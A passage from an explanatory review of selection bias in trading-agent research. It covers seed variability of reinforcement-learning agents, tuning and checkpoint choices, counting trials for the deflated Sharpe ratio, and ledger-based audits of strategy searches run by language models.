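They therefore gave each random portfolio of 15 stocks a fixed daily chance of being replaced, about one in ten, so that it traded almost exactly as much as the median agent. They chose that chance using a separate batch of portfolios, matching only the amount of trading and not the returns. The median of 200 such portfolios returned 189.1%, compared with 189.7% for the agents. An agent picked at random beat a random portfolio 51% of the time, with a 95% interval of 44% to 59%, which is consistent with little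 or no skill. The stocks the agents held earned 0.015% a day more than average, but the median agent's trading cost 0.028% a day.

The medians don't show that 29% of the agents beat buy-and-hold, compared with only 11.5% of the random portfolios. The agents' results must therefore be more spread out at the top. This may be because each agent has lasting preferences for certain stocks, while a random portfolio is redrawn every couple of weeks, so its luck averages out. The 29 winning agents did overlap more in their holdings. On an average day, two of them shared 3.8 of their 15 stocks, compared with 2.9 for agents in general.

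Shared holdings among the winners could reflect skill, or the winners could have happened to favor the stocks that boomed. Lin and colleagues checked this with untrained networks, which can win only by luck. In 2022, 2023 and 2024, the winners among these networks also had more stocks in common than expected by chance. The overlap in the test period was larger among the trained agents, but Lin and colleagues leave open whether it reflects skill. Whether the winners were skilled or lucky, a wider spread of results increases the gain from picking the best agent after the fact.

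### The same seed, trained again

The five runs from a single seed finished anywhere from 83 points behind buy-and-hold to 307 points ahead, a spread of 390 points. Lin and colleagues write that this covers 70% of the range of all 100 agents, but the best agent finished 1,982 points ahead, so the spread is less than a fifth of the full range. They may mean that about 70% of the agents fall between those two results.

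Runs with the same seed began with identical weights, but the graphics processor varied the order of its arithmetic, which can slightly change a total because of rounding. A difference in the last digit can decide whether a stock ranks 15th or 16th, and so whether the agent holds it. The agent then learns from different trades, and the runs diverge over 1,200 episodes. Lin and colleagues consider this mechanism likely but have not measured it.

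Forcing the arithmetic into a fixed order makes training slower but repeatable. In *GzDRL* (2026), which trains agents in a robot simulator, five runs with the same seed produced identical weights at every checkpoint. Results can still change on different hardware. In *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution*, Ardaiz, Budati and Habibnia (2026) trained agents to sell bitcoin at low trading cost. When they repeated the same seeds on a CPU instead of a GPU, 61% of their test results changed, but the averages over 30 runs barely moved. Repeatable training lets other people check a result, but the seed may still be atypical.

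Two agents that have learned nearly the same thing can still earn very different returns. Lin and colleagues also trained agents to imitate the momentum rule. Pairs that started from the same weights shared 13.7 of their 15 holdings on an average day, yet the returns in one pair differed by 311 points.

### Tuning on three validation years

Lin and colleagues then varied eight hyperparameters, one at a time, and trained five agents for each variant. They had decided in advance to keep the variant with the best average validation score. The best variant used a learning rate three times higher than the original setting, which it beat by 13.4 points.

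They then trained five more agents with the original setting, which few sweeps do. These beat the first five by 8.2 points, even though both groups were trained the same way. Chance could therefore account for most of the winning margin. The winner was also the best of at least eight variants, so it was more likely than the control to have benefited from luck.

The higher learning rate did improve validation scores, however. When Lin and colleagues trained 100 agents with it, the median validation score was 13.3 points above the equal-weight benchmark, compared with 6.0 for the original 100 (p = 0.0008). On the test period, 35 of the new agents beat buy-and-hold, compared with 29 of the original ones (p = 0.36). The 95% interval for that difference runs from about −7 to +19 agents per hundred, so tuning might have helped quite a lot or not at all.

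The test result can be unclear even when the p-value on validation is tiny, because training more agents averages out only the luck of individual runs. All 200 agents faced the same three years, 2022 to 2024. If a higher learning rate happened to suit those years, it would look better no matter how many seeds were used.

*CLaC@FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026) gives an example with fewer agents and a sharper change in the market. Bitcoin's price recovered over the validation period, from January 2023 to August 2024, and fell during the test. The agent with the best validation Sharpe ratio, 2.11, lost 23% in the test. The only agent to make money in the test had a validation ratio of 1.87. For Tesla shares, the two best agents on validation were also the two best on the test.

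Tuning may also have made validation scores less useful for predicting how individual agents would do on the test. Among the original 100 agents, those with higher validation scores tended to do better on the test (rank correlation 0.25), and 13 of the top 25 on validation beat the equal-weight benchmark, compared with 35 of all 100. Among the tuned agents, the correlation was 0.02, and only 9 of the top 25 beat the benchmark. Lin and colleagues report this drop but do not claim to explain it. The drop in correlation could be noise, since two groups of 100 with the same underlying correlation would differ by at least that much about one time in nine.

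These choices at least did not use the test period. *Attention-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Portfolio Optimization* (2025) chose the settings for each algorithm that gave the highest Sharpe ratio on the test set. Those settings raised PPO's ratio from 0.73 to 0.78, but no unused data remained to check whether the improvement was real.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Lin and colleagues scored each agent twice, once at the checkpoint with the best validation record and once at the end of training. They did the same for the 32 imitation runs, which used the same network.

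| Agents | Checkpoint | Median test return | Beat buy-and-hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Chosen by validation | 190% | 29 of 100 |
| PPO | Last | 144% | 18 of 100 |
| Imitation | Chosen by validation | 341% | 25 of 32 |
| Imitation | Last | 421% | 31 of 32 |

Validation improved the PPO agents' results by about 46 points. It seems to have hurt the imitation agents. Among the first six imitation agents, the one with the highest validation score was the only one that did worse than buy-and-hold. A plausible reason is that the PPO agents got worse as training went on, so stopping early helped, while the imitation agents kept getting closer to a rule that worked.

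The high returns from imitation also reflect selection. Lin and colleagues chose the momentum rule as the teacher because they knew it had beaten buy-and-hold in the test period. They present the results only as proof that the network can represent a profitable strategy, which rules out one explanation for PPO's failure.

With fewer runs, it would have been hard to tell which checkpoint rule was better. Lin and colleagues continued training eight imitation agents with PPO, then started again from the same eight with a slightly different procedure. The first time, the checkpoints chosen by validation had a higher median return than the last checkpoints, 199% against 142%. The second time, the last checkpoints had the higher median, 272% against 178%. A researcher who chose a rule after seeing the test results could have reported the better figure each time.

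### One market and a hand-picked list

All these figures come from one test period, a strong bull market, when buy-and-hold is hardest to beat. The agents didn't do well in other conditions either. At their last checkpoints, which were chosen without using the validation years, 42 of 100 beat buy-and-hold in 2022, 21 in 2023 and 14 in 2024.

The list of stocks matters more. Lin and colleagues picked the companies partly knowing how they had performed, and all of them traded every day since 2016. Taiwan's main share index began 2025 at 22,832, according to the Taiwan Stock Exchange (TWSE), and closed at 45,355 on the last day of the test, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares close down 0.83%* (2026). The index rose 99%, while the 103 stocks returned 240%.

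The index isn't a like-for-like comparison, because it leaves out dividends and gives large companies more weight. But the median agent and the median random portfolio both gained almost twice as much as the index. Someone who used the index as the benchmark could have announced that most agents beat the market, without choosing among seeds. Lin and colleagues avoided this by comparing the agents with buy-and-hold on the same 103 stocks. They also simulated up to 20 of the companies suddenly collapsing, which lowered buy-and-hold to as little as 175%, and still no more than 43 of the 100 agents beat it.

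### Wide and narrow spreads elsewhere

Seeds don't always matter as much as they did for Lin and colleagues, who trained one network design with one algorithm. The five seeds of *TradingMoE* (2026) returned 49.5% on average with a standard deviation of only 3.3 points, and the worst of them still returned more than twice as much as the best rival method. A spread this narrow is good evidence against a lucky training run, but it doesn't rule out a lucky test period, because all five seeds were tested on the same one.

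The widest spread in Sharpe ratios, from +1.33 to −3.06, is in *AI Trading's Alpha Singularity*, for a PPO baseline called AlphaGen that searches for formulas to predict stock returns. Its Sharpe ratio averaged −0.76 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.2. In *AlphaSAGE* (2025), the same system had a standard deviation of only 0.13 across five seeds. The two studies used different stocks and different tests, so a developer can't take an algorithm's seed sensitivity from someone else's paper.

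Much of the spread in the three seeds' Sharpe ratios may be due to chance. The test lasted 91 days, so each annualised ratio has a standard error of about 1.7. If the seeds had produced unrelated, equally good portfolios, their ratios would still be at least this far apart about 15% of the time.

*AI Trading's Alpha Singularity* compares the baseline's average of −0.76 with its own system Agora's +1.87, and calls this stronger evidence than the comparison with the favourable seed. But Agora ran on only one seed, because a run took about 60 hours of computing and 4,500 calls to a language model. Going by the three baseline results, a fourth baseline run would have had roughly a one-in-five chance of beating +1.87. The difference in daily returns between Agora and the baseline's best seed is not statistically significant either (p = 0.42).

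Sensitivity to seeds is an old problem in reinforcement learning. Rawat describes a 2018 study in which changing only the seed moved scores on simulated robot tasks by as much as 2,000 points, and cites later advice to use at least ten seeds per setting. Ten seeds would still have given only a rough estimate of how often the Taiwanese agents beat buy-and-hold. If 29% of all such agents beat it, there is a 13% chance that at least five in a group of ten would do so.

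A developer who trains only a few agents can also miss a failure completely. Ardaiz and colleagues trained 100 agents with their simplest design, and 11 of them sold no coins in any of the 500 test episodes until the simulation forced them to. Someone who trained only five would have had a 56% chance of seeing no such agent. Reducing random exploration faster during training cut the number from 12 to none in a repeat of the experiment, but with only 30 seeds the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

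## What counts as a trial when agents are trained

Xu and colleagues define a trial by what the researcher may select. A developer who trains 100 agents from 100 seeds and keeps the best one has run 100 trials, because each seed was another chance to be lucky. If the developer reports the median agent instead, the 100 seeds count as one trial, and the extra seeds only make the result more precise.

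For example, a language-model trading agent with four possible prompts and three possible memory settings has 12 configurations. Running each configuration five times produces 60 track records. A researcher who picks the configuration with the best average over its five runs is choosing among 12 trials, while one who is free to pick the best single run is choosing among as many as 60.

The selection rule affects how much of the winner's result is luck, even when the 60 runs are the same. Suppose every configuration is worthless, the test lasts a year, runs of the same configuration have a correlation of 0.6, and runs of different configurations are uncorrelated. The highest of the 12 configuration averages would then be a Sharpe ratio of about 1.3, while the best single run would have a Sharpe ratio of about 2.2. Averaging leaves fewer candidates to choose from and cancels part of the luck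 in each one.

### Eighteen studies of language-model agents

Xu and colleagues checked how 18 published studies handled this. To meet their standard, a study had to keep its selection data separate from its evaluation data or correct for the number of candidates. It also had to report at least three complete runs and how much they varied. The standard applied to 16 of the studies. None met it in full, 15 met part of it, and one reported nothing relevant. Xu and colleagues found no correction for multiple testing in any of them.

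FinMem is an agent with a layered memory. Its developers chose its risk setting by comparing cumulative returns in the test period. They also ran five repeated trials and a significance test, but neither adjusts for choosing the setting on the same data.

Short tests make the problem worse. Of the ten studies with real market prices and complete dates, eight had no continuous test that lasted a year, so the standard error of their annualised Sharpe ratios was above 1. Xu and colleagues picked the 18 studies to cover the main types of design, so the counts don't estimate how common these gaps are in the field. A gap in reporting also doesn't prove that a particular result is inflated.

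### Which choices add trials

The same rule covers everything else that a developer can vary.

| What varies | Adds trials if the developer... | Adds none if the developer... |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | keeps or reports the best run | reports the mean or median of all runs |
| Checkpoints | keeps the one with the best score | always keeps the last one |
| Early stopping | watches the score and returns to its peak | stops after a fixed number of episodes |
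| Hyperparameters | trains under several settings and keeps the best | fixes one setting beforehand |
| Reward functions | compares versions by their backtests | settles on one before any backtest |
| Features (the agent's inputs) | adds or drops some after seeing results | fixes the list beforehand |
| Assets | reports only those that did well | reports every asset on a fixed list |
| Test windows | picks the dates that look best | reports every window |
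| Abandoned experiments | dropped them after seeing a score | lost them to a crash before any score |

Developers can add trials by retraining with new seeds, even if they never compare a batch of agents. A developer might train one agent, see that it loses to buy-and-hold, blame an unlucky seed and retrain with new seeds until an agent beats buy-and-hold. At the Taiwanese agents' 29% success rate, that would take between three and four attempts on average. The resulting paper might describe a single agent, but the failed attempts also count as trials.

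Whether a change to a reward function or feature counts as a trial depends on why the developer made it. Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, tested a portfolio agent in a simulated market and widened the range of one setting after finalising the plan. The original range gave expected returns so little weight that the agent could only minimise risk. Alzahrani reports making the change before looking at any of the study's results. If so, it added no trial. Running both ranges and keeping the one with the higher Sharpe ratio would have added at least one.

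Testing an agent on ten assets adds no trials if the developer reports all ten. But a developer who may report any combination of them has 1,023 portfolios to choose from. Asset selection can also use information from the test period, and counting trials can't correct for that. FinCon, another of the 18 studies, considered only stocks with more than 800 news articles across its training and test periods combined. A trader at the start of the test couldn't have known which stocks would qualify.

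Abandoned experiments are the easiest to lose track of. Xu and colleagues want the log to include failed candidates, changes made after looking at returns, and decisions to stop. They note that a log can't recover exploration that nobody recorded. When the history is incomplete, Chan and Lee report ordinary statistics and describe them as conditional on the strategies in their study, which seems better than guessing the number of trials.

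Recording too many trials does little harm. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* judged its exploratory strategies using the full count in its ledger, which had grown from 545 trials to 1,620 by the end of the exploratory study. That tripling raises K(N) by only about a tenth.

### Counting one real pipeline

*CLaC@FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* describes its search in enough detail to count the trials. The CLaC team, from Concordia University, entered a competition in which agents make one decision a day on Tesla shares and one on Bitcoin. The team used four reinforcement-learning algorithms on each asset and trained agents under 180 randomly drawn hyperparameter settings for each of the eight algorithm–asset pairs.

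Each run lasted up to 2,000 episodes, and the program scored the agent on the validation period every 50 episodes, giving up to 40 scored checkpoints per run and 7,200 per pair. The actual number was probably lower, because a run ended early after ten checks without improvement. The shortest possible run had 11 checks, so the minimum is about 2,000 per pair.

K(N) is 2.73 for 180 trials and 3.78 for 7,200. With a 19-month validation period, the luck thresholds would be about 2.2 and 3.0. The thresholds for the paper's own ratios are slightly different because its validation data contain 324 days for Tesla and 457 for Bitcoin, and its annual returns imply a 252-day year for both assets.

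| Independent trials | What they represent | Luck threshold, Tesla | Luck threshold, Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | Settings for one algorithm | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 720 | Settings for all four algorithms | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 7,200 | Checkpoints for one algorithm | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| 28,800 | Checkpoints for all four algorithms | 3.6 | 3.1 |

The rows for all four algorithms matter because the team also chose among them. It entered DQL, which had the highest validation ratio on both assets, 3.29 for Tesla and 2.11 for Bitcoin. Tesla's 3.29 is above the threshold for all 720 settings but below both checkpoint thresholds. Bitcoin's 2.11 is above only the lowest threshold. Simply holding Bitcoin over the same period gave a ratio of 1.95, so an agent could have come close to 2.11 without any skill at timing the market.

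The checkpoint thresholds are probably too strict for these published ratios, even apart from correlation. After finding the best settings for each pair, the team trained a new agent with them and kept its best checkpoint. Retraining removed the luck of the winning run's seed and checkpoint, but not any luck in how well the settings suited the validation period. Choosing among up to 40 new checkpoints then added some more luck.

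The size of the search doesn't bias the test results, because none of the validation scores used prices from the test period. In *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, Nikolopoulos (2026) simulated worthless strategies and chose the one whose t-statistic was furthest from zero. On the data used to choose it, that strategy's average absolute t-statistic rose from 0.81 with one candidate to 3.48 with 1,000. On separate data, it stayed between 0.77 and 0.83, about what would be expected from a single worthless strategy.

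This protection applies only to DQL, the agent the team had already chosen. Its test ratios, 1.38 for Tesla and −0.55 for Bitcoin, contain no selection bias from the search, although each still has a standard error of about 1. The team also tested its other three algorithms, and according to the abstract, one of them, DDPG, performed best on both assets. Picking the best of four after seeing the test results counts as four trials. Over a test of that length, the best of four independent agents with no skill would have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.0 on average, and DDPG's ratios were 1.44 for Tesla and 0.23 for Bitcoin. The team kept DQL as its competition entry and wrote that switching because of one test period would be selection bias.

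### Correlated trials

The 7,200 checkpoints are far from independent. An agent often makes many of the same trades after another 50 episodes of training, and all the agents for one asset face the same prices. There are three common ways to estimate the effective number of trials.

The Kish formula uses ρ̄, the average correlation between pairs of trials:

effective N = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ̄)

The eigenvalue measure uses the whole correlation matrix, the table of correlations between every pair of trials. Its eigenvalues, written λ, show how much of the variation lies along each independent pattern:

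effective N = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

This equals N² divided by the sum of the matrix's squared entries. If four trials consist of two unrelated pairs of identical copies, both formulas give an effective number of 2.

The clustering method by López de Prado and Lewis counts groups of similar trials and determines the number of groups automatically. CAIA, an association of investment analysts, notes that the method doesn't assume the same average correlation across all trials.

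To compare the three, suppose a developer trains ten worthless agents, saves 20 checkpoints of each and scores all 200 on one year of validation data. The correlation is 0.9 between checkpoints from the same run and 0.5 between checkpoints from different runs, so the average over all pairs is 0.54. The best checkpoint's Sharpe ratio then averages about 1.60.

Correlation also lowers V, the variance of the measured ratios, because shared luck doesn't spread them out. Luck gives a single one-year ratio a variance of 1, but the variance measured across the 200 would be about 1 − 0.54, or 0.46.

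| Method | Number of trials | Threshold with V = 1 | Threshold with V = 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every checkpoint | 200 | 2.77 | 1.88 |
| Clustering, one group per run | 10 | 1.57 | 1.07 |
| Eigenvalue measure | 3.3 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Kish formula | 1.9 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Ignoring correlation gives 2.77, which is much too high. Using both an effective number and the measured variance gives at most 1.07, which is much too low because it counts the correlation twice. If every pair of trials had the same correlation, the full count with the measured variance would give the right average. Here it gives 1.88, which is somewhat too high. An analyst who prefers an effective number should combine it with the variance that independent trials would have, which is 1 in this example.

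Even then, the Kish formula and the eigenvalue measure give thresholds that are far too low. The Kish formula calculates how many independent observations would give an equally precise average, not how much luck raises the best result. If every pair of trials has a correlation of 0.5, the formula never gives more than 2, however many trials there are. But luck would raise the best result from 7,200 such checkpoints as much, on average, as the best from about 150 independent ones.

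In Nikolopoulos's simulations of 500 strategies, where groups of strategies shared the same underlying returns, the eigenvalue measure's predictions of the winner's score were within 4% of the simulated average. Nikolopoulos doesn't claim that the measure works for every pattern of correlation, and reports that it gets worse when the strategies come close to forming a single noisy group. Agents trained on one asset may closely resemble such a group.

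Clustering gives a threshold of 1.57 with V = 1, but it comes this close partly by luck. López de Prado and Lewis's method also re-estimates V from the groups, as *Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading* explains. If the developer treats each run's average ratio as one trial, V is about 0.4 and the threshold is 1.0. That is about right for a developer who chooses the run with the best average, but it leaves out the roughly 0.6 added by choosing the best checkpoint within each run.

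*Equity Strategy Backtesting* applies an eigenvalue method to the strategies' settings instead of their returns, so near-identical settings don't count as separate searches. This makes sense for fixed trading rules but is less suitable for trained agents, because runs with identical settings can end up holding very different stocks.

The estimates can also disagree on real searches. Gençay reports that about 100 strategies proposed by a language model amounted to 6 to 8 effectively independent ones. The Kish sizes for searches of that length were typically 14 to 32. K(N) is about 1.4 for seven trials and 2.1 for 32, so the choice of estimator could raise the threshold by half. Gençay uses the full count during a search and calculates effective numbers only afterwards, partly because near-copies could otherwise lower the threshold through both N and V.

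Li, Liu and Liu (2026), in *VST*, also counted every trial, in their case 852 stock portfolios produced by a team of AI agents. The portfolios' Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.42, which gave a threshold of 1.36. The 20 portfolios they selected had ratios between 1.50 and 1.98. They describe 1.36 as an upper bound because the portfolios were correlated. But they measured the standard deviation across the same portfolios, so it already reflects some of the correlation. The true threshold may therefore be closer to 1.36 than their description suggests.

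### Every possible combination, or only what ran

All these methods start from a list of trials, and researchers disagree about whether to include combinations of settings that were never run. Alzahrani's plan listed two or three values for each of eight settings, which makes 2,916 configurations. With five seeds per configuration, the total is 14,580, which Alzahrani used in the deflated Sharpe ratio. The study ran only a small fraction of them. Its two main sets of agent tests compared 12 and seven methods, with five seeds each.

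One argument for counting every combination in the grid is that readers can check the number against a plan written before the results, whereas they have to trust the researcher about how many runs took place. Alzahrani also objects to using "a count of runs that happened to finish", which could depend on crashes or on when the researcher gave up. And a researcher who stops at the first good result might have tried many more settings if the early ones had failed.

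The argument for counting only the configurations that ran is that one nobody scored can't be selected by luck. Gençay counts only the candidates that the program backtested and the starting strategies. The size of a full grid also depends on how finely the researcher divides each setting. The CLaC team drew learning rates from a continuous range, so its search has a definite number of runs but no finite number of possible combinations.

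Alzahrani multiplies the number of trials by five seeds, which is hard to justify under Xu and colleagues' rule. Each seed generated a new simulated market, and the study reported averages across seeds, so nobody could pick the luckiest seed. Without the seeds, the grid has 2,916 trials and K(N) falls from 3.95 to 3.55. The plan also records an upper bound of 145,800 trials, for which K(N) is 4.47. Counting only the 60 runs in the main comparison would give a K(N) of 2.35 if each were a separate, independent trial.

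None of the performance margins in Alzahrani's main comparison survived deflation at 14,580 trials. The study doesn't claim that its agent performs well, so a strict count does little to weaken it. But counting thousands of settings that nobody tried could lead a developer to reject a good agent, so the number of scored candidates is the better main count there. The developer can also use the full grid to check whether the conclusion would change under the strictest count, provided they choose the main count before seeing which one the agent passes.

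## Language-model searches judged by their own record of trials

A language model can propose, backtest and revise trading strategies for hours without supervision, and its operator may see only the final one. In Gençay's system, one program runs all the backtests and records each result in a trial ledger, which makes it hard to lose count of the trials. The ledger supplies N and V for the deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR). In the August 2026 study of this system, no strategy found by a language model passed.

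### What the model could build and trade

The model builds a strategy by calling tools rather than writing code. The tools let it add a feature such as 252-day momentum, combine features into a signal and choose a type of portfolio. The system checks every call and returns any error for the model to fix. No feature on the permitted list uses future prices, and the simulation delays every trade by a day. The checks also made the search more productive. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, produced 99 usable strategies in 100 attempts, while a version that wrote whole plans without these checks produced none in 60.

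Gençay ran the system on two markets. The first was 453 large US companies, and every 21 days the simulation picked the 200 most heavily traded. The model searched on data from 2017 to 2021 (the design period), and Gençay held out 2022 to 2025. The second market was 39 exchange-traded funds covering shares, bonds, commodities, currencies and bitcoin, with 2007 to 2016 as the design period and 2017 to 2025 held out. The simulation charged each trade a commission of 0.01%, a spread of 0.02% and a cost for moving the price. It charged a further 0.5% a year for bets against a stock.

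The list of companies is recent and includes only eight that stopped trading during the sample, so most companies that failed are missing. This should inflate the backtested returns of any strategy that buys stocks after a fall, because the data leave out stocks that never recovered.

### The hundred-candidate search

GPT-4.1's best strategy was a contrarian one of that kind. Each month it ranked stocks by unusual trading volume and by the relative strength index, which compares a stock's recent gains with its recent losses. Its Sharpe ratio in the design period was 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks in equal amounts.

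The ledger had 102 entries, including a few starting and comparison strategies, and the luck threshold was 1.21. The winner's Sharpe ratio of 1.69 exceeded the threshold by 0.48, or about 1.1 standard errors, which gives a DSR of 0.86. Over the four held-out years, its ratio was 0.18 and it gained 4.7%, while holding the stocks gained 40.8%. The 95% interval for the held-out ratio runs from −0.80 to 1.14, so the strategy may have some merit, but a true ratio near 1.69 is very unlikely.

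With the same spread of Sharpe ratios, the winner would have passed the DSR test if only about 25 trials had been counted, and someone keeping notes by hand could easily have lost track of the other 77. In Gençay's system, the model can't get a score without adding an entry to the ledger, but the ledger doesn't cover experiments run outside the system.

Allowing for correlation between the trials could also have changed the conclusion. With seven effectively independent trials, in line with Gençay's later searches, and the variance that luck alone would produce over five years, the threshold falls to about 0.6 and the DSR rises to 0.99. The held-out result doesn't depend on any of these choices, so it is better evidence against the strategy than the DSR.

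### A failed winner with a PBO of 0.01

The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) for this search was only 0.01. On its own, that would suggest a very reliable choice. Gençay reports PBO for four searches by language models:

| Search | PBO | Winner's design Sharpe ratio | Winner's held-out Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, 100 stock strategies | 0.01 | 1.69 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1, one stock strategy refined over a grid | 0.11 | −0.80 | −0.75 |
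| Claude Sonnet 5, 100 stock strategies | 0.51 | 0.44 | −0.33 |
| GPT-4.1, funds | 0.80 | 0.37 | −0.23 |

PBO stays low as long as the winner keeps beating the median candidate, and in the first search most candidates lost money. If the median strategy loses 5% a year, a winner that makes 15% a year in one half of the data and 1% in the other will rank near the top both times, even though most of its profit has gone. In the second search, a more extreme case, the strategy lost money even on the data used to develop it, yet PBO was only 0.11.

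Near-copies among the strategies may have lowered PBO further. The 99 strategies in the first search used only 22 different combinations of features. If several were versions of one idea that suited the design period, the winner in one half of the data would probably be one of them, and so would tend to do well in the other half too.

PBO also covers only the design period, so a strategy that worked throughout 2017–2021 will have a low PBO even if it stops working in 2022.

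In the fund search, the PBO of 0.80 was a useful warning because Gençay could calculate it before looking at the held-out period, in which the strategy lost 21%. The estimate is coarse, though, because the ledger had only 20 entries. All four winners also did poorly on held-out data, whatever their PBO.

### A strategy that saw the next day's return

Gençay planted a strategy that traded on the next day's return, using a feature the language model couldn't select. The strategy had a DSR of 1.00, and PBO didn't detect the leak either. Deflation corrects only for luck, and luck can't explain the strategy's Sharpe ratio of about 35. Even the best of 10^1000 worthless strategies would be expected to reach only about 30 over five years.

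A ratio of 35 would make most people suspicious, but smaller leaks are more dangerous because their results look like skill. If a leak had raised a strategy's ratio from 0.5 to 2.5, the strategy would have passed the DSR in the hundred-candidate search, and few readers would have questioned it. Gençay concludes that a system needs both a restricted set of tools to keep future data out and deflation to correct for luck.

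### What passed, and five profitable runs that did not

Gençay calls a strategy certified if the 95% interval for its held-out Sharpe ratio lies entirely above zero. This standard can be met, since two passive holdings met it in the fund experiment. An S&P 500 index fund had a ratio of 0.85, and an equal mix of all 39 funds had 0.71. But these holdings had nine held-out years, which included a long bull market. Holding all the stocks in the stock data would have failed, with a ratio of 0.60 and a standard error of about 0.5 over only four held-out years.

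Gençay then repeated a smaller version of the stock search five times, with 18 trials in each ledger. Every run ended with a volatility-breakout strategy, which trades when a price moves unusually far. On the held-out data, the five strategies gained between 26% and 33%, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70, about the same as for holding the stocks. Their DSRs were only 0.15 to 0.29, and none was certified. Three of the five strategies were nearly identical, so the runs count as much less than five independent confirmations.

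These strategies might still be good, and Gençay accepts that a strategy can fail certification and still work. One with a true ratio of 0.6 has only about a 22% chance of certification after four years, and one with a true ratio of 1 has about a 52% chance. The rejections show that these searches produced no convincing evidence of skill, but they are much weaker evidence that language models can't find good strategies.

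### A second record of failures

*Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) reports on about two dozen research campaigns run with another system. In some, a language model proposed the rules, while others tested a fixed grid. The campaigns covered index options, daily trading rules, company earnings and bitcoin contracts on Kalshi, a prediction market.

Zhang divides the data into a discovery period, a validation period and a final holdout that a campaign can open only once. If the program crashes after opening the holdout, it still counts as used. The system rejects near-duplicate strategies before they use up a trial. Each ledger entry contains a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the previous one, so nobody can delete a failure unnoticed. To pass, a strategy must meet all of a fixed set of conditions, such as remaining profitable when trading costs rise.

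The language model's most promising strategy came from its thirteenth run in one campaign. The strategy sold same-day insurance on Mondays and Tuesdays against a fall in QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index. Its Sharpe ratio was 2.94 in discovery and 3.34 in validation, so a system that relied on validation alone would have accepted it. The ratio fell to 0.26 on the holdout, and the average profit per trade was about 90% lower. The validation and holdout periods each lasted about six months, which gives each ratio a standard error of about 1.4, so the true decline may be smaller than measured.

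Zhang also lists mistakes that the system's conditions didn't catch at first. In a grid of 232 daily rules, four passed discovery, some of which bought after a 20-day fall and others after a 20-day rise. If both work, the signal is irrelevant, and the profit came from holding funds in a rising market. In another campaign, only one of 138 hypotheses about bitcoin contracts passed, and it relied on trading volume from the same period it was supposed to predict. A list of permitted features therefore prevents leakage only if someone has checked when each feature becomes available.

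Two findings survived. In the first, stocks with a larger share of their trading off the main exchanges had lower returns afterwards, with t-statistics between −3.1 and −5.8. A Bonferroni correction for two dozen campaigns would require an absolute t-statistic of about 3.1, which the weakest result barely reaches. Many campaigns tested dozens of rules, and counting each rule as a trial would raise that threshold. In the second, stocks that fell on days of market-wide crashes tended to recover. Zhang had registered the opposite hypothesis, that such moves would continue, so this finding especially needs testing on new data.

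Gençay and Zhang each designed a system, ran it and judged the results alone. Gençay also wrote the November follow-up, in which 36 of 37 searches with a built-in threshold reported no certifiable strategy. Gençay has published the evaluation code and search records, and Zhang has published the engine and offers the full campaign records on request. Neither study reports a replication by anyone else.

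### Research or search?

*MadEvolve* argues against treating a language model's proposals as random trials. The proposals draw on knowledge of markets and can build on earlier results, so the paper argues that the model does research as well as search. If the model's ideas were good, profit would rise on both the selection data and unseen data, whereas a search that only fitted noise would raise profit on the selection data but leave profit on unseen data flat.

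The paper's system rewrites code that trades bitcoin every minute. It selects programs by their 2024 profit and tests them on January to October 2025. In the most ambitious run, language models produced 743 candidates. The paper recorded the test profit of each new leader, which rose from $47,000 for the original program to $724,000 for the last. The test period wasn't used for selection, so luck in the search can't explain the rise.

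The paper also compares the result with the best of 335 random draws centred on the original program's profit. The final program was 103 standard deviations above the original on the selection data and 45 above it on the test data. These numbers are much less impressive than they look because they are based on profit in dollars, and the final program traded 15 times as much. Under the paper's model of trading costs, the original program would have earned about $380,000 in the test, 22 standard deviations above its actual profit, if every trade had been 15 times larger and nothing else had changed.

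The final program did earn almost twice that amount, and the test Sharpe ratio, which larger bets alone don't raise, rose from 3.82 to 5.65. Over 283 days, each ratio has a standard error of about 1.1. If the two programs' luck were unrelated, the improvement would be only slightly larger than its standard error. They trade the same coin, so they probably share some luck, which would make the improvement more convincing.

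A held-out test can't rule out faults in the simulation, however. *MadEvolve* combines prices from several exchanges, which, according to the paper, may create patterns that no single exchange has. The simulation also fills every limit order completely once the price passes the limit. Both problems affect the test period too, and *MadEvolve* states that its results don't transfer directly to live trading.

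The same paper's other experiments had mixed results. One search found features that doubled the accuracy of price forecasts on test data, but test profit fell from $47,000 to $28,000 before the researchers retuned the trading settings. After they retuned both versions, the new features earned $160,000 and the old ones $103,000, but the Sharpe ratios were equal. In a separate comparison using Claude Code, one run improved profit on the selection data by 607%, while another with a slightly different prompt improved it by 49%. If a researcher can choose between prompts after seeing such results, the trials run with every prompt should be counted.

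A study of stock-return predictors provides further evidence that language models make informed proposals. In *Can AI Do Financial Research?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 propose accounting formulas to predict returns over seven rounds. Of the 280 proposals, 159 were significant in the predicted direction, whereas luck alone would produce about seven. They kept 38 that each added something to the others, and 24 of those passed a Bonferroni correction for 365 tests. More of the 38 failed because known factors already explained their returns.

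The share of significant proposals rose from 44% in the first round to 78% in the sixth. But the model saw results from the same data after every round, and Liu and colleagues deliberately held out no data, so the rise could reflect learning, overfitting or both. The first-round proposals came before any feedback, but the model had probably read decades of published research on the same stock returns. That research was itself a large search that isn't recorded in any ledger.

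*Report2Alpha-Bench* (Zhang, Yang and Meng, 2026) did test language models' stock-picking formulas on later data. Four models started from brokers' research reports and improved the formulas using data from 2022 and 2023. Their average score on unseen data from 2024 and 2025 rose from 25.4 out of 100 for the first round's ideas to 48.4 after six more rounds. The models' selected formulas had almost the same average Sharpe ratio on the training data, but their test scores ranged from 26 to 75. The best model was still proposing about 15 ideas in the last round, compared with six for one of the weaker models, so more trials didn't mean more overfitting. The study is small, with one run per model on each of seven reports. Its scores ignore trading costs, and the language models may have seen information about the test years when they were trained.

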